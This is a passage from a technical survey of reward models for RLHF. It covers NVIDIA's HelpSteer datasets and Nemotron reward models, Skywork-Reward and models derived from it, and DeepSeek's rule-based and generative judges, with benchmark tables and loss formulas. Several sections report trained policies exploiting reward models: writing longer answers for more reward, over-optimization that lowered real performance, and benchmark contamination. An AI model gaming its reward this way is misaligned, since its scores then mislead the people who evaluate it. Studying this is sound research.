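| Bradley-Terry, margin loss | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled loss | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1% |
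| Writing a justification, then choosing | 88.1% |

Regression and Bradley-Terry training scored about the same once Bradley-Terry training used the strength of preferences. Combining them added 0.7 points to the better of the two scores. NVIDIA gained the last 0.4 points by moving the model's weights further in the direction the second stage of training had moved them. Differences this small on one benchmark are weak evidence for any ranking of the methods, but the low score of the models trained to imitate people's written justifications is harder to dismiss. Those models did better (90.0%) when they only named the winner.

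The five-attribute model had adjustable weights but was 0.6 points less accurate, and NVIDIA prioritized accuracy. Its best model, released as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, outputs a single score with no fixed scale. On RewardBench, the scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. The model led the benchmark in October 2024, narrowly ahead of a Skywork reward model whose training data included HelpSteer2. It trailed Skywork's model by 11 to 19 points on three groups of difficult test pairs where GPT-4 had supplied the correct answers, but by at most about 2 points where people had supplied them.

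### From reward model to chat model

NVIDIA used the new reward model to train Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm simpler than PPO that needs no value function. The policy generates four answers to each prompt, and training compares each answer's score with the average of the other three. If the scores are −2, −4, −5 and −6, the first answer gets $-2-(-5)=3$, so training makes it more likely. This suits a Bradley-Terry model because training only compares answers to the same prompt.

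On Arena Hard, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to difficult prompts, the starting model scored 55.7. Training it with DPO gave at most 52.9, PPO gave 58.6 and REINFORCE gave 85.0. Wang and colleagues suspect that PPO's learned value function made its training less stable. REINFORCE also made answers 27% longer, but length probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the REINFORCE model also did well on a second benchmark that corrects for length. GPT-4 Turbo judged both benchmarks, and the researchers warn that it is weaker than some of the models it compared.

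### HelpSteer3

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) added code and languages other than English, both of which HelpSteer2 had excluded. It has 40,476 examples: 18,638 general, 8,857 on code, 8,063 in 13 other languages and 4,918 on science and mathematics. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions annotated the data through Scale AI and the translation company Translated. NVIDIA required a relevant degree for the science questions, software work experience for code, and fluency for the other languages. Annotators could search the web but not use language models. They gave preferences and short justifications, but not the five ratings used in HelpSteer2.

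NVIDIA trained two Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one on the English data (general, science and code) and one on the multilingual data. It then used each reward model to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with an algorithm closely related to REINFORCE. Before this training, the Llama model scored 62.4 on Arena Hard. The table includes the older Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward for comparison. RM-Bench and JudgeBench test whether a reward model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

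| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy's Arena Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
| Older Nemotron reward model | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |

The multilingual model was more accurate than the older one on both tests but produced a much weaker policy. Accuracy again seems to have failed to predict usefulness, though different prompts may have contributed to the gap, because each policy was trained on prompts from its own reward model's data.

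Style may also have contributed. The English model chose the correct answer over the wrong one 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. The multilingual model's accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. A policy trained against the English model could therefore earn more reward by writing long answers, and GPT-4 Turbo may have rated them higher as well.

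The labelling instructions affected the results for code, because NVIDIA had told annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on these comparisons picked the correct program on JudgeBench 54.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. The instructions suit working programmers, who have to read each other's code, but not tests that measure only correctness.

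The same paper reports NVIDIA's first successful generative reward models. The model wrote its own reasoning rather than imitating human justifications, as in 2024, and reinforcement learning rewarded it when its scores matched the human preference. The best model on each test scored 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench. Averaging 32 judgements per answer raised these scores to 85.5% and 78.6%. One judgement took over 100 times as much computation as a Bradley-Terry score, and the researchers considered the generative approach much less practical for RLHF.

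### Written judgements in Nemotron 3

Seven months later, NVIDIA was using a generative reward model for that purpose. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and are harder for a policy to exploit. NVIDIA built this one by training Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-235B on HelpSteer3, public votes from Chatbot Arena and synthetic safety data.

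The reward model reads two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It then gives a ranking score from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). During training, it loses one point for each point of difference between these three scores and the human labels, and 10 points for breaking the output format. If the human labels are 4, 2 and 2 and the model predicts 4, 3 and 3, its reward is −2.

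The policy generates 16 answers per prompt, and judging every pair would take 120 comparisons. NVIDIA instead arranges the answers in a circle and compares only neighbours, which takes 16. Each answer appears in two comparisons, once in each position to offset any position bias, and its reward is the average of its two scores. If two neighbours tie on helpfulness, the ranking score separates them. For example, two answers with scores of 4 and a ranking score of 3 become 4.5 and 3.5. Comparing only neighbours loses some precision, because a judge that sees answers side by side may well score an average answer higher next to two poor ones than next to two good ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes another NVIDIA model trained with this kind of reward model, reports comparing all pairs instead.

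Answers became longer during RLHF, mostly because the policy's reasoning grew, although the reward model was given only the final answer. NVIDIA therefore added a bonus for brevity, calculated separately for reasoning and answer. A program measures the length, whereas HelpSteer2 used human ratings of verbosity. The shortest of a prompt's 16 samples gets half a point more than the longest, and the bonuses are shifted to average zero so that prompts needing long answers aren't penalised as a whole. The shortest answer gets a further half point if its quality score is in the top fifth. Verbosity fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy.

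### Larger policies and larger judges

For its next model, NVIDIA again started the reward model from Qwen3-235B but trained it to follow written principles. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) explains that these principles let NVIDIA guide behaviour on subjects such as safety and the model's identity. They serve a similar purpose to the regression model's adjustable weights. The training data included HelpSteer3, Arena votes and newer human preferences. NVIDIA used the reward model's scores throughout reinforcement learning, alongside tasks that a program could check, and then in a final stage that consisted only of RLHF.

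Over-optimization remained a problem with generative judges. As NVIDIA's policies grew, they increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when it was smaller or less capable than the policy. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA responded by building a reward model from Ultra's own 550-billion-parameter supervised model and training it on more data. Meta had started Llama 2's reward models from its chat model for a related reason.

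NVIDIA used Ultra's reward model to train a specialised chat model rather than to score the final policy directly. Training ran over several rounds, and NVIDIA changed the principles between rounds to target weaknesses without retraining the reward model. This chat model was one of more than ten teachers for Ultra. Ultra wrote answers, and training made each token more or less likely depending on whether the relevant teacher gave it a higher or lower probability than Ultra did. Earlier, a generative reward model had picked the best of several answers from GLM-5, a Chinese open model, for Ultra's supervised chat data.

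According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA kept this arrangement for Nemotron 3.5 Super, released in October 2026, but trained the alignment teacher with a lower-compute variant of Ultra's reward model and newly collected preferences. The finished model can also do best-of-$n$ sampling without a separate reward model. On a test of computer tasks, it made five attempts at each task, graded them in pairs and submitted the winner, which raised its success rate from 62.7% to 71.9%.

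### How open is the data?

Lambert writes in his textbook that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He names the HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent releases of human preferences. In *Lecture 8* of his course, he says instead that "very few" open models meet this standard and that HelpSteer offers the best examples.

NVIDIA has released HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 under a licence that requires little more than attribution, and the papers give the annotation guidelines, vendors and filtering rules. It has also published the weights of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and Ultra's generative reward model, although Meta's licence governs the Llama-based model.

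The strict version of Lambert's claim still holds fairly well for NVIDIA's models. The reward model and preference data for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct are public, but the model started from a Llama model that Meta had already trained on unreleased comparisons. Nemotron 3 Nano is closer to a counterexample, because its human preferences came from HelpSteer3 and public Arena votes, but its reward model started from Qwen3, whose developer hasn't released equivalent data. OpenAssistant was arguably a counterexample in 2023, with labels from volunteers, so the claim is best read as applying to current models.

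NVIDIA has also become less open about its newest labels. It says only that the additional preferences behind Nemotron 3 Super were collected more recently. For Ultra, it released the reward model but listed no new human preference dataset, and its list of released Nemotron 3.5 models includes no reward model. Contracts may be part of the reason. Lambert notes that data vendors' standard terms often forbid buyers to release the data they buy, so a company that wants to publish its labels must negotiate that right before collection starts.

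## Skywork-Reward and the open models built on its data

Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, released two reward models in 2024. It trained them on about 80,000 preference pairs selected from public datasets, whereas NVIDIA paid annotators for new preference data. The larger model took first place on RewardBench. Other developers then built on Skywork's data or weights, and soon most of the top models on the leaderboard used one or the other. In 2025, Skywork released a second series, trained on 26 million pairs.

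### Where the 80,000 pairs came from

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, drew on seven public datasets, four of which belong to a series called Magpie:

| Source | Pairs selected | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | ArmoRM, an earlier reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | People |

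Magpie is wholly synthetic. Llama models, prompted with only the marker that opens a user's turn, generated both the questions and the answers. ArmoRM scored five answers to each question, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair. About 73% of Skywork's labels therefore came from another reward model, and only 17% came from people.

Before selection, the pool held about 378,000 pairs, 93% of them from Magpie. Liu and colleagues ranked the Magpie pairs by the average of the two answers' ArmoRM scores. They kept the top 30% in mathematics, the top 30% in coding and the top 10% of everything else, so half of the selected Magpie pairs are about mathematics. This ranking does not depend on the gap between the two scores, so a pair scoring 0.20 and 0.10 ranks level with one scoring 0.16 and 0.14.

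ArmoRM often gave higher scores to answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model than to those from 70-billion-parameter ones. The team attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and subtracted 0.1 from the smaller model's scores and 0.05 from those of the older large model. After this adjustment, the team kept only 42 of the small model's roughly 98,000 pairs. The team thus relied on ArmoRM to compare answers from the same model, but not from different models.

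WildGuardMix supplied safety examples, in which the chosen answer is a refusal if the prompt is harmful and a helpful answer if it is harmless. An early version of the reward model handled the straightforward prompts well, so the team turned to the adversarial ones, which are written to mislead a model. Training on all the adversarial pairs hurt general accuracy more than it helped safety. The team therefore kept only those that the early version ranked correctly, which improved safety with little loss of general accuracy. This rule probably removed many mislabelled pairs, but it also removed the correctly labelled pairs that would have been most useful for training.

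### ArmoRM's changing weights

ArmoRM, built on Llama 3 8B, predicts 19 separate ratings for each answer. NVIDIA's early regression models also predicted several ratings, but combined them with fixed weights. ArmoRM chooses the weights according to the prompt. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, describes the two steps of its training. The first fits the ratings by regression. The second freezes that part and trains a small gating network on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The final score is

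$$r(x,y) = \sum_{m=1}^{19} g_m(x)\, r_m(x,y)$$

where $r_m$ is the $m$-th rating and $g_m(x)$ its weight for prompt $x$.

Leaving aside other ratings, an answer might rate 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. If the gating network treats the prompt as a routine coding question and gives safety a weight of 0.1, the answer scores 0.83. If the prompt is about poisons and safety gets a weight of 0.8, the same answer scores 0.34. Users can inspect the ratings and weights to see why an answer scored badly.

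ArmoRM's 19 ratings come from eight datasets. The largest is UltraFeedback, whose responses were rated by GPT-4, so many of the preferences in Skywork's data derive from GPT-4's ratings through ArmoRM.

### How much the selection helped

Skywork's two reward models start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Google's Gemma 2 27B, both already fine-tuned for chat. The team replaced the output layer and trained for two epochs. For comparison, it trained the same base models on the unfiltered pool and on Preference 700K, a popular mixture of older datasets that includes HH-RLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback.

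| Training data | RewardBench, 8B | RewardBench, 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| Skywork's pool, 378,000 pairs | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| Skywork's selection, about 80,000 pairs | 92.5 | 93.8 |

Most of the gain came from changing the sources, which added 4.5 to 4.9 points, although Liu and colleagues present the result as showing that data quality matters more than quantity. Selecting the best fifth of the new pool added another 0.7 to 1.2 points and greatly reduced the compute needed for training.

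The team also tried seven alternatives to the standard Bradley-Terry loss on the 27B model. Bradley-Terry scored highest, at 93.8, but four of the alternatives were within half a point, too close to separate on one benchmark. One alternative did much worse, at 87.6. It pushes every chosen answer's score up and every rejected answer's score down separately, without comparing the two. This penalises a model for scoring a rejected answer to an easy question above a chosen answer to a hard one, even though the rejected answer may be better.

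### The overlap with RewardBench

While Liu and colleagues were writing their paper, RewardBench's maintainers told them that about 5,000 prompts in one Magpie dataset closely resembled prompts in the benchmark. The overlap appeared to be unintentional. The maintainers suspected that Llama 3.1 405B, which generated the dataset, had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and reproduced them.

Skywork removed 4,957 pairs, released the rest as version 0.2 and published the removed pairs separately. After the correction, the 8B model's RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27B model's from 93.8 to 94.3, although the 27B model lost 1.5 points on the benchmark's difficult chat questions.

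Removing overlapping prompts from the training data did not lower the models' scores, which suggests that the first models had not benefited from seeing the test prompts. A familiar prompt is little help to a reward model unless the training pair also favours the kind of answer that the benchmark counts as better. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs favoured the kind it counts as worse. Preference 700K also suggests that overlap alone does not raise scores, because it has nearly three times as many overlapping prompts as Skywork's first version but produces much lower scores. The maintainers' script still flagged 445 prompts in version 0.2, so the correction did not remove every match.

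A developer can also overfit a benchmark without training on any of its questions, by trying many data selections and keeping those that score well. This kind of overfitting is harder to rule out. With further filtering, the team raised its models' RewardBench scores to 96.8 and 95.5, but it did not release these versions, partly because it could not tell whether they were better reward models or just fit RewardBench more closely.

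### INF-ORM, QRM and URM

Three of the best-known models derived from Skywork's work each changed a different part of the design.

INF-ORM, from the Chinese company INF, kept Skywork's corrected pairs and added the strength of each preference. In *INF Outcome Reward Model*, Yang, Qu and Tan (2024) had GPT-4o rate each chosen answer as slightly better, better or much better than the rejected one. They used these ratings in NVIDIA's scaled loss but changed its weights to 1, 3 and 10, so a strong preference counts ten times as much as a slight one, rather than three times. GPT-4o had no option to rate the rejected answer as better, so this step could change the weight of a wrong label but not correct it.

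The INF team also started from a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and replaced the single output layer with two layers. Finally, it averaged the weights of two trained models, which had scored 94.3 and 94.4 on RewardBench. The merged model scored 95.1 and led the leaderboard in December 2024.

QRM, by Dorka, predicts a range of scores instead of a single one. For each of ArmoRM's 19 ratings, it estimates 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The training loss for a quantile $\tau$ multiplies the error by $\tau$ when the true rating is above the prediction and by $1-\tau$ when it is below. At the 5th percentile, the loss for predicting a point too high is 19 times the loss for predicting a point too low, so training moves the prediction to where about 5% of ratings fall below it. A gating network like ArmoRM's then combines the ratings.

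A developer can use the range to discourage answers that some people would hate. Dorka trained a policy on the expected value of $-e^{-\lambda r}$, which falls steeply for low rewards. With $\lambda = 1$, an answer certain to earn 0.5 scores −0.61, while an answer equally likely to earn 0 or 1 scores −0.68, although both average 0.5. The resulting policy had higher low-end rewards than one trained on the average, with about the same average reward. These rewards are QRM's own estimates, so they do not show that people would have found fewer bad answers.

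Dorka's original experiments used a Llama 3 reward model from another group. For the better-known 8B version, Dorka used Skywork's 8B reward model as the frozen base and trained the gating network on Skywork's first dataset. Dorka later released another version trained on the corrected data.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) also started from Skywork's 8B reward model in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (URM). They gave it a new output layer that predicts a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$ for each of HelpSteer2's five ratings. During training, they sampled a score $\mu + \alpha s$, with $\alpha$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and compared it with the true rating. In the released model, *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B*, a gating layer trained on Skywork's pairs combines the five ratings.

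The training loss is an odd way to learn uncertainty. Averaged over the noise, it equals

$$E\left[(\mu + \alpha s - R)^2\right] = (\mu - R)^2 + s^2$$

which is lowest when $s$ is zero. The model therefore never gains by admitting doubt. Lou and colleagues nonetheless found that scores with a small spread were more reliable, perhaps because the spread shrinks fastest on familiar kinds of answers. They also tried maximum likelihood, which does give the model a reason to widen the spread where ratings vary, but it scored 91.7 on RewardBench, compared with 92.9 for the first method and 92.5 for Skywork's unmodified model.

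A second way to estimate uncertainty is to train three URMs with different random seeds and measure how much their scores differ. In DPO and PPO experiments, leaving out answers with uncertain scores produced better policies than using all the answers. *RewardUQ* (2026) later provided a common framework for checking whether a reward model's confidence bounds are well calibrated.

### One family on the leaderboard

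In the October 2024 ranking that Skywork published, seven of the top twelve models came from Skywork or started from its weights. The seven included Skywork's Critic, a judge that compares two answers directly. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) later traced 16 of the top 20 models to the same base model or very similar training data. They also described progress in open preference data and reward models since September 2024 as stagnant.

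Their tests on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, show how little the modifications to Skywork's 8B model achieved elsewhere:

| Reward model | Starting weights | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B, first version | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 92.5 | 70.1 |
| QRM 8B | Skywork 8B | 93.1 | 69.5 |
| URM 8B | Skywork 8B | 92.9 | 69.9 |
| Skywork 27B, version 0.2 | Gemma 2 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 |
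| INF-ORM 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 95.1 | 73.8 |

QRM and URM scored higher on RewardBench than the Skywork model they were built on, but had slightly lower averages. A 27B version of QRM did worse, with 94.4 on RewardBench and an average of 65.0. INF-ORM improved on both measures, but it is much larger than the Skywork models, so the table cannot show how much of the improvement came from GPT-4o's marks.

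A second reward model is a better check for over-optimization if it was trained independently of the first. Anthropic scored its policy with a preference model trained on separate comparisons. Using URM to check a policy trained against Skywork's 8B model is a much weaker test, because URM started from the same weights and probably kept many of the same mistakes. ArmoRM is not fully independent either, since it supplied most of the labels.

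### InternLM2-Reward

InternLM2-Reward is a better choice for checking another reward model's scores. It is part of InternLM2, a family of open language models from China, and comes in sizes of 1.8, 7 and 20 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 2.4 million unreleased preference pairs in English and Chinese, some labelled by people and some by AI.

They also changed the loss. With $p = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, the model's probability for the labelled choice, it is

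$$\text{loss} = -\left(1 - 2\max(p - 0.5,\, 0)\right)^{\gamma} \log p$$

This loss gives full weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly and less weight to pairs that it already ranks correctly. With $\gamma = 2$, the weight falls to 0.64 at $p = 0.6$ and to 0.04 at $p = 0.9$. Training therefore concentrates on hard pairs, which may be informative or mislabelled. On Skywork's data, the model trained with this loss scored 0.4 points lower than the one trained with the ordinary loss.

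The 20B model averages 67.1 on the seven benchmarks, below Skywork's 27B model, but it does better on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more polished style. InternLM2-Reward chose correctly 62.8% of the time on that part, compared with 55.8% for ArmoRM and 42.1% for Skywork's 27B model. Skywork's model did worse than guessing, so it was often choosing answers by their style.

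### How Skywork-Reward-V2 scaled up

For the second series, the team collected SynPref-40M, a set of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. More than 99% of the pairs contain text written by language models. The 2025 paper, revised in March 2026, describes a two-stage process.

In the first stage, a language model annotates each pair with the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a user would want from a good answer, and a guideline for judging that pair. People then check a small share of the pairs. They must look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they make the final decision themselves. Their decisions are the "gold" labels, and language models supply "silver" labels for many more pairs.

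The team repeated the following steps eight times, starting from the 80,000 pairs of the first series:

1. It trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones.
2. It searched the unchecked pool for pairs similar to those the reward model had found difficult. If the model gave the correct choice a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, the search returned eight similar pairs. Otherwise it returned $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which is four pairs at $p = 0.6$ and one at $p = 0.9$.
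3. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar gold-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples, and their votes decided the label.

People also labelled more gold pairs during this stage, which produced about a million pairs in all. Fewer than 20 annotators, some of whom also wrote the paper, worked for about nine months at 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels in total. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

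The second stage handled the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labellers. If a pair's original label matched the prediction of the best first-stage reward model, the pair needed no new annotation. Otherwise, the language models labelled it, again with gold examples as a guide. The team also trained a separate reward model on gold labels alone and used it in a second filter. This filter kept a pair if its original label matched the gold model's prediction and also matched either the language models' label or the best first-stage model's prediction.

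Of the 40 million pairs, 26 million remained for training. The team reasoned that most of the other 14 million probably had their labels the wrong way round, so it also trained an experimental model with discarded pairs added to the data and their two answers swapped. People who checked samples agreed with 86% of the labels the filters had kept and 92% of those the filters had reversed. With Skywork's older 8B model as the filter, they agreed with 69% and 57%.

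### Results of the second series

The eight models range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and start from Qwen3 and Llama models. All use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B, for comparison | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 73.8 |
| V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 74.4 | 70.9 |
| V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 75.2 |
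| V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 93.0 | 74.7 | 81.1 | 77.1 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 79.3 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 85.8 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B with swapped pairs | 97.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 88.6 |

The 1.7B model's average beats that of a model 40 times its size. The two 8B models trained on the same 26 million pairs, but the one built on Llama scores 6.5 points higher, so data does not explain everything. The Llama-based model scores about the same as the combined vote of the language models that labelled the data (86.0), and it costs far less to run. On JudgeBench, it scored 80.0, below the 86.2 of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its highest setting.

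The improvement carried over to training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B model and then trained it with reinforcement learning against different reward models. Before reinforcement learning, it averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. The average fell to 31.6 with the old Skywork 8B model as the reward, even though that reward model scored 93.1 on RewardBench. It rose to 34.4 with the old 27B model and to 40.9 with the new Llama-based 8B model.

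### Quality or quantity

Adding more data without curating it did little to improve the reward models. A model trained on nearly all the popular open preference datasets averaged 68.9 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 68.8 for one trained on UltraFeedback alone. In tests with an early 16-million-pair version of the collection, adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought no improvement over the starting model. An 8B model trained on a curated sample of about 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of the 16 million, beat the best earlier 70B model.

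To find out which part of the curation mattered, the team trained reward models on the data as it grew over the eight rounds:

| Treatment of the data | Score at the start | Score after eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no filtering | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, no human labels | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, rejected pairs swapped | 73.0 | 83.0 |

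More data helped once the labels were good, and most of the improvement came from human guidance. In a separate test, however, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the starting model by only 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had the generated guidelines, and to 3.2 when they could use search engines and language models as well. Much of the benefit the paper credits to human annotation therefore seems to come from checking facts and code, which annotators often cannot do without tools.

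This process reduces the variety of preferences in the data. Annotators followed a written guideline for each pair instead of their own taste, prioritized objective and uncontroversial questions, and discarded pairs they could not decide on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out minority preferences. The process also favors pairs like those in the benchmarks, which mostly have a clear right answer, so the scores probably overstate how well the models predict choices that depend on taste.

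### Users and licences

Researchers are the most visible users of these models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models for social bias. They chose Skywork's corrected 8B model and ArmoRM for closer study partly because these had the most downloads of any dedicated reward models in the group in July 2026. The older models were therefore still popular a year after their successors appeared. Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, used the first Skywork models and URM as baselines. Their own 8B model, trained on about 40,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, scored 71.1 on RM-Bench, compared with 70.5 for Skywork's 27B model. Choi and colleagues used a Skywork model to choose preference pairs for DPO. Developers can also use CAMEL-AI's *SkyworkRewardModel*, a component that downloads a Skywork model and scores messages with it.

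Skywork released the weights of both series, including the eight models in the second. For the first series, it also released both versions of the 80,000 pairs, so anyone can retrain the models or look for bad labels. Skywork's community licence covers the first series and allows commercial use under certain conditions. The paper on the second series says that the sources of SynPref-40M permit redistribution, but its list of contributions describes the dataset only as collected and curated and does not mention releasing it.

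## DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi: rule checks and written judgements

DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, publish the weights of many of their language models and describe how they trained them. All three use programs to check answers where possible, as in mathematics and coding, and learned judges for most other tasks. Since 2025, the judge has increasingly been a language model that writes out its assessment, and sometimes it is the same model that is being trained. The laboratories have released few of their learned judges, mainly DeepSeek-GRM and several scorers from Qwen.

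### Rules first: DeepSeek-V3 and R1

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two sources of reward for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model. When a rule can check a response, a program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code on test cases. A learned reward model scores the other responses. When a correct answer can be worded in many ways, the reward model compares the response with a reference answer. For creative writing, it receives only the question and the response.

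DeepSeek trained this reward model from supervised checkpoints of V3. The preference data included both each reward and the reasoning that led to it, and DeepSeek says this makes the model harder to exploit on some tasks. V3 also judged its own answers to open-ended questions, an idea DeepSeek took from Anthropic's Constitutional AI. On RewardBench, V3 scored 87.0 with one judgement per pair and 89.6 with a majority vote over six judgements.

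A month later, DeepSeek dropped learned scorers from reasoning tasks altogether. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) begins with an experimental model, R1-Zero, that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Its reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. The algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which, like the REINFORCE method NVIDIA used, compares answers to the same question. In a group of 16, each answer's advantage is

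$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format, and four are correct and earn a reward of 2 while the other twelve earn 1. The mean reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the question.

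With these rules alone, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of this stage, whether they judge whole solutions or single steps, because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. It also said that retraining them would take a lot of computation and complicate the pipeline. The first reason is easy to believe, since R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 512 answers each, about 5.3 million answers in all, and any of them might have exploited a flaw in a learned reward model.

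The rules also had a drawback, because they checked almost nothing about the reasoning. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the model meant for users, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer reasoning they can read.

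### R1's two reward models

R1 also had to answer ordinary requests, and for these DeepSeek trained two scorers:

| | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 66,000 preference pairs | Responses to 106,000 prompts |
| Labels | Judgements by DeepSeek-V3 | "Safe" or "unsafe", under written guidelines |
| Training method | Comparing two responses | Classifying one response at a time |
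| Text it scores | The final answer only | The reasoning and the final answer |

The helpfulness model has R1's architecture with a scalar output added. The paper doesn't name the checkpoint that supplied the model's starting weights, or say whether people or a model labelled the safety data.

To label a helpfulness pair, DeepSeek asked V3 for four judgements, put the two answers in random order each time, and averaged the results. It kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, much as Meta had discarded near ties for Llama 3. It also kept the chosen and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour length.

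DeepSeek still limited the preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement learning stage, because the policy began to exploit them when trained on them for longer. In DeepSeek's example, the reward kept rising while the policy got worse at competitive programming. OpenAI had found the same over-optimization with summaries.

### DeepSeek-GRM: principles, critiques and votes

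A scalar reward model always gives the same answer the same score, so running it again adds nothing. A model that writes its judgement can produce a different one each time, and a developer can combine several. Researchers from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University built DeepSeek-GRM around this idea and described it in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025). The main version started from Google's Gemma 2 27B. It works in three steps:

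1. It reads the question and the responses and writes principles for judging them, such as accuracy or suitability for a child.
2. It critiques each response against those principles.
3. It gives each response a score from 1 to 10.

The model writes its own principles for each new question. The researchers first fine-tuned it on sampled judgements that had reached the right verdict, then used reinforcement learning with a simple rule that gave a judgement a reward of 1 if its scores put the best response first and −1 if they didn't. This makes principles that tend to lead to correct scores more common. The method needs preference labels but no human-written critiques, which had worked poorly when NVIDIA trained models to imitate them.

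At the time of use, the model produces several judgements and adds up the scores. A second network, the meta reward model, can first rate each judgement and discard the weaker ones. It is an ordinary scalar model, trained to predict whether a judgement reached the right verdict. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of rainbows for a ten-year-old. Answer A is technical and answer B is simple, and the model writes three judgements:

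| Judgement | Principles | Score for A | Score for B | Meta reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy, suitability for a child | 6 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Clarity, accuracy | 7 | 8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | Technical depth | 9 | 4 | 0.2 |
| **Sum of all three** | | **22** | **20** | |
| **Sum of the best two** | | **13** | **16** | |

With plain voting, A wins because the third judgement, which applied an unsuitable principle, had the widest gap between its scores. B wins once the filter removes that judgement. Adding scores also allows finer distinctions, since three judgements can total anywhere from 3 to 30.

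DeepSeek-GRM-27B averaged 69.9 on four benchmarks with one judgement per question. Voting raised the average to 70.6 with 8 judgements and 71.0 with 32. When a filter removed bad judgements, these averages rose to 72.0 and 72.8. Filtering 8 judgements therefore improved the average more than collecting 24 extra ones, and used roughly a quarter of the compute.

The researchers also trained scalar models of the same size for comparison. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reproduces the results, which here use a single judgement from DeepSeek-GRM. The first two columns come from PPE, a benchmark with one part on human preferences and one on correctness.

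| Reward model | Human preferences | Correctness | RMB | Average of these three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 64.3 |
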